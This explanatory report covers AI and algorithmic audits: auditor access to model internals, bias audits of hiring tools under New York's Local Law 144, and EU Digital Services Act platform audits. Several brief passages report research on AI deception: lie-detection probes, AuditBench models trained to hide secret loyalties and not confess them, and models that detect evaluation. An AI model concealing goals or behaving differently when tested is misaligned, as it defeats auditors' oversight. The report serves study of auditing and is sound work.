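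The third task used recorded conversations in which language models had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probes were given the question and the reply but not that instruction. On the same scale, access to one hidden layer raised scores by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they reached 0.98. But scores varied by model. Probes given only the text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, where deeper layers kept improving the score and extra data could make up for missing access.

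The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by changing an answer under pressure, some probes did no better than guessing, and more access could make the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra detail led the probes to learn the particular lies in their training set. An auditor with deep access and a detector that scored very well in testing could therefore still miss a new kind of deception.

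The simulations leave out much of a real audit. The small classifiers used only five input features and artificial data. The fairness probes learned from 1,155 other models whose gaps the researchers already knew, and few auditors would have such a training set. Some of the reported scores are the best of 64 runs, which overstates the probes' typical performance, though a better method might score higher with the same resources. The study also didn't cover training data, documents or further training of the audited model. The figures are more useful for showing that auditors' needs differ between tasks than for deciding how many queries a regulator should demand. Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor who can't get access to a model's internals may be able to negotiate for more queries or computing power instead, but that this won't work for every task.

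When Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient, outside audits of leading models had mostly been black-box. Industry had argued against deeper access. Google, lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. Goyal and colleagues tested access to activations, not source code. Their results give Google's view some support for measuring a fairness gap, but none for catching manipulated answers.

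Auditors with deeper access also need good tools. *AuditBench* (2026) describes 56 language models built with hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained not to confess them. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially other models that wrote varied prompts for it. Much of the 2024 argument still holds, because it also covers work that querying cannot replace, such as further training to bring out dormant abilities or tracing a fault to the training data.

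### When the auditor sees unrepresentative behaviour

An auditor can measure accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion if customers get something different from what the auditor saw. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during the test. An AI company could likewise show auditors a better-behaved version of its system or hand over only favourable records. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests in advance could improve the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

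The mismatch can also arise without any intent to deceive. Developers often change a model in the weeks before release, so evaluators may not have tested the version that goes on sale. Some models can also detect when they are being evaluated.

Access to the live system lets an auditor compare the deployed product's answers with those of the version the company supplied. For a hiring tool, the auditor could choose its own sample of last month's applicants and ask for the scores they received.

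Brundage and colleagues build such a check into their scale of four assurance levels. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors at this level largely trust the company's statements and can't detect deliberate concealment. At the second level, which might cost $1 million or more, they confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, but still assume that the company isn't deceiving them. Detecting most concealment would require the third level, which involves years of continuous monitoring and which Brundage and colleagues did not consider feasible in January 2026. They also propose simpler protections, such as random checks of logs and safe channels for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

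### Why companies refuse access, and the proposed answers

Companies have reason to worry about their trade secrets. Even an ordinary API can help a rival train a cheaper imitation of a model, and output scores can reveal details of its architecture. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also worried that outside evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. A month earlier, both companies' chief executives had offered evaluators the same access as employees, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, responded by asking for the access that a company's own internal assessor would have. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, had said in 2025 that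 assessors should get only the minimum information necessary.

Privacy and security are separate objections to giving auditors access. Training data and logs can contain personal information, such as the CVs of people who never agreed to an audit. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and a list of known weaknesses would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safety training to plan a cyberattack, though they think leaks by evaluators are unlikely. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, and the staff may have little experience of it.

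Several of the proposed answers let auditors examine a model without taking a copy away:

- **Remote analysis.** The auditor sends its tests to the company's servers, which run them on the model and return the results. In one variant, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data first.
- **Secure on-site review.** The auditor works in a controlled room or on a monitored company device. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
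- **Legal duties.** Contracts impose confidentiality, limit what each auditor may see and set penalties for leaks. Financial auditors already work under such terms.
- **Secure enclaves.** Protected hardware lets the auditor run a test while the company's model and the auditor's questions both stay private. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

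These measures protect better against auditors copying a model than against auditors learning from what they see. An auditor working remotely could still reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal values, and Casper and colleagues describe the design of a secure and flexible interface as an open problem. On-site review avoids most of that risk. Auditors could still disclose what they remember, but companies already accept that risk with their own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. Companies have even less reason to refuse a bias audit of a hiring tool, because it can often rely on outputs and applicants' records, from which the company can remove names.

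Some protections for the company would weaken the audit. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. But Brundage and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then prepare its models for them.

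## How bias in hiring tools is audited

An auditor can check a hiring tool for bias with little more than a spreadsheet that lists each applicant's sex, race and result. New York City's Local Law 144 requires roughly this kind of check every year for automated tools that screen people for a job or promotion. The law applies only when the tool's output is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules conclusions reached in other ways.

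### The audit step by step

The method comes from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

1. The auditor collects historical data, meaning records from employers' actual use of the tool. The auditor may use test data, meaning any other data, only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit.
2. The auditor calculates a rate for each group. For a tool that picks people or sorts them into classes, this is the selection rate, the share of the group that the tool moves forward or puts in a given class. For a tool that gives scores, it is the scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample.
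3. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The result is the group's impact ratio.
4. The auditor does this separately for the two sexes, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race.
5. The auditor may skip the impact ratio of a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and rate.
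6. The auditor counts the applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The other calculations leave these people out.
7. Before using the tool, the employer posts a summary on its website. It gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of unknown applicants, each group's size, rate and impact ratio, and the date the employer began using the tool.

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The men's impact ratio is 1, because theirs is the highest rate, and the women's is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

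For tools that give scores, auditors always compare the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. This can hide a larger gap at the employer's cut-off. For example, equal numbers of men and women might apply, with scores that follow bell curves of the same width but a men's average that is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54% of the men and 46% of the women would score above the median, so the women's impact ratio would be 0.85. If the employer interviewed only the top 10% of applicants, it would select about 11.8% of the men and 8.3% of the women, a ratio of 0.70, but the published ratio would still be 0.85.

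### A measurement without a passing mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the department's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, and nothing in the rule would stop the employer from using it. A rejected applicant might cite such figures in a discrimination lawsuit under other laws.

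Readers tend to compare the ratios with 0.8 anyway, a threshold that comes from the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines of 1978. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a substantial disadvantage. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls it a rule of thumb.

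An audit completed in May 2026 found results close to that threshold. The table shows the results by race from PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026), which covers a screening tool the accounting firm was about to introduce. The last column is calculated from PwC's figures.

| Group | Applications | Passed | Impact ratio | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more races | 3,955 | 86.2% | 1.00 | 13.8% |
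| White | 24,464 | 86.2% | 1.00 | 13.8% |
| Black | 6,550 | 83.2% | 0.97 | 16.8% |
| Hispanic | 6,674 | 80.3% | 0.93 | 19.7% |
| Asian | 41,715 | 70.3% | 0.81 | 29.7% |

Every impact ratio is above 0.8, yet Asian applicants failed the screen more than twice as often as White applicants. The ratio compares success rates, so it stays fairly high when most people pass. With this many applications, the 16-point gap is almost certainly not due to chance. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways that matter for the jobs, but someone who checked only for ratios below 0.8 would miss the gap. PwC reserves the right to argue that the law doesn't cover its use of the tool.

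When a group is small, the ratio can instead suggest bias where there is none. In another of the department's examples, 7 of 17 Native American women advanced, for a ratio of 0.79. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

The 2% exclusion lets auditors leave out such unstable figures, but it works badly for very large samples. The company pymetrics, now owned by Harver, sells online games that employers use to screen applicants. A 2025 audit of these games, published with pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, gives no impact ratio for applicants of two or more races because they made up less than 2% of the sample. The sample included 2,440 of these applicants, enough to measure their selection rate to within about 2 percentage points. The reported rates imply an impact ratio of 0.89.

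### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the published ratios ignore them. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, use a simple formula to show how much this could matter:

s / (a + x) ≤ the group's true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Here a is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is how many of them advanced, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. At both limits, all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The tool rejected them all at the lower limit and advanced them all at the upper limit.

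If the earlier example, in which 40 of 100 women advanced, also included 30 applicants of unknown sex, the women's true rate could be as low as 40/130 (31%) or as high as 70/130 (54%). Dividing by the men's rate, which the method holds at 50%, gives an impact ratio between about 0.62 and 1.08, but the audit would still report 0.8.

The tool processed those 30 people, so somebody knows how many advanced. If all 30 were women and 15 advanced, the selection rate for women would be 55/130, and dividing that by 0.5 would give a ratio of 0.85. The law doesn't require auditors to publish results for applicants who don't state their sex or race, but Gerchick and colleagues want them to.

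In the 2025 pymetrics audit, 317,513 of 474,711 applicants, about two-thirds, were of unknown race. The published impact ratio for Asian applicants is 0.91, but the same formula gives anything from 0.14 to 1.57, depending on the race and results assumed for the unidentified applicants. Neither extreme is believable. For example, the lower one would require every unidentified applicant to be Asian and the tool to recommend none of them, although it recommends about half of the applicants whose race is known. Still, 0.91 describes only the third of applicants who stated their race, and they may differ from the rest.

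### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of job. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, partly because employers can largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

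In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex combined. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

In an earlier, smaller collection of 13 reports, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found that 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. This is compatible with the 53% figure because a full audit has 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of being low, about 60% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. The 53% figure therefore doesn't mean that half the tools are seriously biased, especially as some low ratios come from tiny groups. However, Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers have a reason to post favourable audits and withhold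 the others, so tools without a published audit may do worse.

Missing data add more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. For the audits that reported how many, Gerchick and colleagues used their formula to show that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. That figure allows for all of these applicants belonging to one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28%. The lower figure is more realistic, but Gerchick and colleagues doubt the assumption behind it because they read earlier research as suggesting that people who withhold this information differ from those who give it.

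The audits are also hard to compare. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 by definition, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did, mostly because the auditor had not used the group with the highest rate as the comparison. For two HackerRank tools, which detect plagiarism and analyse images, a high rate was unfavourable because being "selected" was the worse outcome. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't tell which job the tool was for. Such problems may go uncorrected. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the state comptroller found the city's own reviews of bias audits inadequate.

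Some auditors add a verdict that the law doesn't require. BABL AI marked every section of its 2025 pymetrics audit "pass". The firm's criteria require the company to explain any ratio below 0.8, so a tool with a low ratio can still pass. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit that ended in failure. This may be because, under its stated method, the firm writes the final report and certifies the tool only after the company has passed. BABL AI's report states that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free", but pymetrics wrote in its cover document that the audit ensures its tools are "fair and unbiased".

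### Whose applicants are in the data

An employer can post an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. New York City lets auditors pool historical data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it has never used the tool or if it gives the auditor its own records. An employer that contributes records on 300 applicants could therefore post an audit of 300,000.

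Readers often can't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues think the audits of HireVue's interview software posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington likely include results from the same analyses. An airline, a bank, a drug maker and a clothing retailer presumably attract different applicants and set different cut-offs.

Pooling across jobs can also cancel out real gaps. Suppose a vendor screens 100 men and 100 women for warehouse jobs, and another 100 of each for office jobs. For the warehouse jobs, 50 men and 30 women advance. For the office jobs, 30 men and 50 women advance. The impact ratio is 0.6 for women in the warehouse group and 0.6 for men in the office group. Across both jobs, 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women advance, so both ratios are 1.

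*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study of four million applications mentioned earlier, found this effect in real hiring data from the platform pymetrics. The data cover 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so all the impact ratios were about 0.9 or higher.

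Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, after correcting for false alarms from running hundreds of tests. By that standard, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. The affected positions were popular, receiving about 26% of all applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates. The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule apply to one job at a time, while the city's worked example appears to merge data across jobs and even employers. Harver did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked for comment on the study.

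The 2025 pymetrics audit, which pools applicants from 2024, found impact ratios of at least 0.91, with Black applicants selected at the highest rate. This differs from the earlier data, but pooled ratios looked acceptable then too, so the audit can't show whether the gaps at individual jobs have closed.

Merging the stages of a hiring process can also hide gaps. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a statistically significant disparity. Breaking the results down by stage and kind of job revealed five disparities, including an impact ratio of 0.79 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs. *Applied and Filtered* argues that an audit under New York's Local Law 144 would have found the system non-discriminatory. That claim goes a little too far, because the New York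 method measures the tool's own output, whereas the Barcelona comparison runs from registration to hiring. An audit of the shortlisting could still have missed the mid-salary gap if it merged all salary levels.

Test data can be worse than pooled data. Only 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data, but some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in another case the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Such results are almost no evidence of how the tool treats real people. PwC had not yet used its tool either, but it supplied records of real applications from the previous ten months, which are much better evidence.

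### The pymetrics and HireVue audits of 2020

Before New York passed its law, two makers of hiring tools invited outsiders to examine more than a table of results. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* describes the audit that Wilson, Mislove and colleagues carried out at Northeastern University in the summer of 2020. At the time, pymetrics built a model for each client by having the client's current employees play its games, then looked for applicants who played similarly. The company said it released only models that met the four-fifths rule.

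The Northeastern team tested that claim. They had the source code, internal documents, records of seven completed client projects and the full data from one of them. They read the code to check that it calculated impact ratios correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also fed the system corrupted data to try to make it approve a biased model, but every attempt failed. They looked at the safeguards against human error and at how the code filled gaps in players' data, and concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

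The audit team had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, how pymetrics customised models for clients, or pymetrics's yearly checks on models already in use.

Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, paid in full before the team delivered its findings. The contract, published on the team's *Algorithm Audits* page, let the researchers publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problems. These are good protections, but *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), the peer-reviewed version of the audit, includes pymetrics staff as co-authors.

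Bommasani and colleagues' data come from the same period but show adverse impact at many positions. Both results can be right. Before releasing each model, pymetrics tested it on a sample of people who had played the company's games, and the Northeastern team confirmed that this test worked. Bommasani and colleagues studied the people who later applied for each job, and those applicants may have differed considerably from the sample. The yearly checks on models in use might have caught the problem, but the audit did not cover those checks.

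HireVue's audit relied more on interviews. The company commissioned it from ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about harmful algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, ranking applicants for first jobs by scoring their recorded job interviews and games. ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a client and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. It then agreed on a list of fixes with the company.

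This approach found a problem that impact ratios based on scores alone would probably have missed. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech or sound. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed by ethnic group, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers. The company began scoring short answers automatically, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside.

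ORCAA did not examine the assessments that HireVue builds for individual clients or test whether scores predict job performance. It accepted HireVue's word that the fixes were in place. ORCAA reported that the assessments meet the four-fifths standard but gave no selection rates, so readers can't check the result. It also warned that the case it audited was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business, but HireVue (2021) called it "a representative use case" when announcing the results. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing would not produce accountability on its own.

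### The case for a narrow measure

New York's method has had defenders from the start, including pymetrics, which stood to benefit from a rule it could already meet. In Wired's *New York City Proposes Regulating Algorithms Used in Hiring*, a company spokeswoman called the bill "moderate, but in a powerful way". She accepted that the audit requirement could be tougher but said it was unclear how to do that in practice.

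There is a good case for a single standard number. An auditor can calculate it without seeing the model, and Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that deeper access adds little to measuring a gap between groups. A company can't improve its ratio by persuading the auditor, as it might in an audit based on interviews. If everyone calculates the number the same way, applicants and regulators can compare tools. The published audits don't yet allow this because auditors use different data, cut-offs and comparison groups, but the city could fix that with tighter instructions while keeping the measure.

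Wright and colleagues prefer the term "disparate impact audit" to the law's "bias audit", because the method captures only one kind of bias and only for race and sex. It leaves out age and disability, for example. The method also doesn't test whether a tool picks good workers, so even a tool that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.

The strongest criticism concerns how auditors group the data. Bommasani and colleagues want them to measure adverse impact separately for each position, which would use the same formula and need no more access to the model. But many positions have too few applicants. Even with four million applications, Bommasani and colleagues had enough data on Black applicants to test only 772 of the 1,746 positions. For a small employer with few vacancies, pooled data may be the only usable data.

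Vendors like Harver already hold the records, so they could publish the pooled ratios together with the number of positions below 0.8 and the number too small to test. Employers with enough applicants could also check their own results. HireVue says that Dr Landers, who carried out a later audit of its assessments, recommended studying each one for adverse impact on the customer's own applicants once it was in use. The company says it has introduced these studies where they are technically feasible.

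## How large online platforms are audited in the EU

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, are much broader than New York bias audits, which each measure the results of one hiring tool. Every year an outside firm must judge whether a large platform or search engine has met each of several dozen legal duties. These range from precise duties, such as sending a receipt to people who report illegal content, to open-ended ones, such as reducing "systemic risks" to elections, public health or children.

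The audits cover services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Meta, Google, X, LinkedIn, TikTok, AliExpress, Booking.com, Zalando and Pornhub among the designated companies. In August 2026 the Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, classing ChatGPT as a search engine. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that they have until the end of December to meet the additional duties. A service's first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor must finish its report within a year of that start. ChatGPT's first audit report should therefore be ready by about the end of 2027.

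### From engagement to publication

Article 37 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires the audits. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). An audit runs as follows:

1. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, after checking its independence and expertise. They sign an agreement that lists every duty to audit, the timetable and a way to settle disputes.
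2. Before any testing, the platform describes its internal controls (the checks it uses to make sure it complies), the benchmarks by which it judges its own compliance, and the relevant algorithms. The auditor can then request any other data it needs, including personal data, and must get access to staff, premises and test environments.
3. For each duty, the auditor estimates how likely the service is to break the rule, how likely the platform's controls are to miss an error, and how likely the auditor is to miss it too. Higher risks call for more thorough work.
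4. The auditor tests the controls and analyses evidence of compliance for every duty. It has to test the algorithms themselves only where it has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary. Any sample must be representative, and the auditor must justify its size.
5. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and combines the conclusions into an overall opinion. If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends changes and a timeframe for them.
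6. The platform has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt an implementation report. It can reject a recommendation, but must explain why and describe any alternative measures.
7. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of the audit's completion, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It may remove confidential information from the public version.

Even with these deadlines, audit reports can describe conduct from more than a year earlier. The first round of reports came out at the end of 2024, and the first audit of YouTube, which Google (2024) published, covers 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024.

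The auditor must reach its conclusions with reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level. The auditor needs enough good evidence to be confident that it hasn't missed a breach that would change its conclusion, but it doesn't have to check everything. It decides in advance how large a deviation would matter. If a platform has to acknowledge reports of illegal content, an auditor might check several hundred reports and tolerate a handful of missing acknowledgements. The regulation doesn't give a percentage for "high", so two careful auditors can set different thresholds.

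### How one breach decides the overall opinion

An auditor's conclusion on a duty is "positive" if the platform complied and "negative" if it didn't. "Positive with comments" also means the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on the platform's benchmarks or suggests improvements that don't affect the conclusion. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why.

The overall audit opinion uses the same three labels. It is positive only if every conclusion is positive, and a single negative conclusion makes it negative. A platform that meets 59 duties and breaches one therefore gets the same overall opinion as a platform that breaches 30. The accounting firm EY tries to compensate for this with extra grades. Its second-round audit of the Google Play app store, published by Google (2025), separates full non-compliance from partial compliance and marks the partial breaches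 that Google had already fixed.

### What the published rounds found

Nineteen services published audits in the first round. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Among the social networks, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and FTI Consulting audited X. Every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions (Compact, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*).

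The second round, in late 2025, covered 23 services. Temu and the pornography site XNXX should also have published reports but had not by December. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 19 negative overall opinions. Stripchat, another pornography site, got a positive opinion, and Snapchat got a positive opinion with comments. EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating them on so many points.

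The conclusions on individual duties look much better. In the second round, 79% were positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative, compared with 72%, 17% and 11% a year earlier. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, calls this a steady improvement. But the figures for each round add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. Such duties made up 17% to 20% of the total for Facebook, Instagram and Zalando. The second round also included four services that were not in the first.

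The table gives KPMG's second-round figures for some of the main duties, as percentages of the services audited on each duty. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Duty (article of the DSA) | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people who report content what the platform decided (16.5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Publishing figures on content moderation (15.1) | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
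| Protecting minors' privacy and safety (28.1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assessing systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reducing those risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Describing how recommendations work (27.1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offering recommendations without profiling (38.1) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

Platforms failed most often on Article 16.5, which requires them to notify people of a decision without undue delay and tell them how to challenge it. Auditors can check this duty against records, and the share of negative conclusions on it rose from 15% to 43% in a year. On the vaguer duties to assess and reduce risks, fewer than a third of services received a positive conclusion without reservations, but auditors mostly expressed their reservations as comments rather than as negative conclusions.

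The results for Wikipedia and X show how much depends on the auditor's method. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to 23%, the highest share of any service. But its auditor gave one result per article of the law, and KPMG applied that result to every duty in the article, so one failure could count several times. X received no negative conclusions, yet its new auditor, BDO, issued a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. The delegated regulation provides for a negative opinion only when at least one conclusion is negative. EY faced the same problem at Facebook and Instagram and gave no opinion.

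### How EY audited YouTube's recommendations

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos or posts a user sees. Under the DSA, a platform must describe the system's main parameters in plain language and let users change any options it offers. Very large platforms must also offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like.

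*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked these and two other sets of duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round. All the auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than financial accounts. The standard lets auditors inspect documents and samples of code, watch processes, interview staff, seek confirmation from outsiders and repeat procedures themselves.

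When EY audited YouTube's duties on systemic risk, it compared the recommender system with the company's published description. It read the model's documentation and code and found that the main parameters matched (Holznagel, 2025, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*). To check the users' options, EY changed the settings and compared the recommendations before and after. It concluded that users' choices influence the main parameters, and YouTube passed.

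Reading the code is a strength of this audit because an outside researcher couldn't have done it. The test of the options is weaker. Solarova and colleagues point out that EY reported no measure of how much a user's choice matters compared with the system's other inputs. A feed also changes between visits as people upload new videos, so a before-and-after comparison needs a second account whose settings stay the same. Under the delegated regulation, auditors should take personalisation into account when choosing a sample, for example by drawing on different groups of users. EY may have done all this and described it in a confidential annex, but readers of the public report can't tell.

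EY also declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel calls this a white flag. The exclusion is defensible when auditing the duty to describe a recommender system, since a platform can describe a harmful system accurately, but much harder to defend when auditing the duty to assess systemic risks. The law lists the design of recommender systems among the factors a platform must examine in that assessment.

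EY checked that Facebook and Instagram users could find and change the option to switch off profiling at any time, and passed both platforms. Campaign groups had complained that the choice didn't last, which Holznagel thinks probably breaks the law, but EY didn't mention this. KPMG was more cautious about TikTok. It couldn't confirm that the options had worked all year because it couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes to the system. Solarova and colleagues see a troubling pattern in which auditors who admitted the limits of their tests gave platforms worse results than auditors who made broad claims without publishing supporting figures.

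They recommend testing with simulated users. An auditor could, for instance, set up one account that watches football and another that watches cookery, then switch off profiling on both. If the first account still got mostly football and the second mostly cookery, the option wouldn't be working. Such tests would also help check what platforms say about themselves. In earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything.

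### Criticism of the audits

Many of the law's key terms have no agreed meaning, and auditors often left platforms to define them. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no case in the Facebook audit where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. Meta took "timely" handling of complaints to mean within 72 hours. It counted a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, a threshold Holznagel considers surprisingly lenient. FTI did more at X, using published readability tests to judge whether the terms of service were in plain language.

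The delegated regulation is partly responsible, because it requires auditors to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. If a platform meets its benchmark but the auditor has reservations about the benchmark, the auditor should give the conclusion "positive with comments". A platform with a lax benchmark may therefore receive nothing worse than a comment. Holznagel argues that the auditor must still assess compliance with the law rather than with the platform's interpretation of it.

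Auditors also accepted very different evidence of compliance with the same duty. The DSA bans targeting adverts through profiling based on sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation. At YouTube, EY checked that advertisers could choose only from a list of permitted categories. At Meta, EY relied partly on contracts that made the advertiser responsible for the data. KPMG tested whether TikTok's software blocked adverts containing forbidden keywords. None of these checks would reveal whether an algorithm targeted people indirectly, using harmless-looking data that correlates with their health or sexual orientation.

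The largest gaps are in areas the Commission is investigating. For this reason, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions at Facebook, including the duty to assess systemic risks. Auditors also gave no opinion on some of the risk duties of AliExpress, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors were following guidance from their industry group, the European Contact Group, whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO.

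FTI ignored that guidance when it audited X. It concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks, but never produced it. X's policy was to leave more borderline posts online but limit their reach. FTI objected that X had treated this policy only as a safeguard, although it could also create risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO then withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. Albert sees the switch as a sign that a platform can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one.

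Even where auditors gave a conclusion on systemic risks, they mostly checked procedures. A platform must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but didn't say whether any particular launch should have triggered an assessment. Yet the delegated regulation requires auditors to analyse whether a platform's safeguards are effective, including by comparing how the platform dealt with each risk before and after it introduced the safeguards.

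In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) propose that auditors examine samples of actual content. A sample taken before moderation shows what people upload, and one taken afterwards shows what users see. Legally trained reviewers would classify the posts in each. If 2% of uploads but only 0.5% of visible posts were illegal, moderation would be removing about three-quarters of the illegal material. A simple random sample works poorly for rarer content. If one post in 10,000 is illegal, a sample of 1,000 will contain no illegal posts about 90% of the time. This is a good reason to design sampling methods for each risk, as Sekwenz and colleagues suggest.

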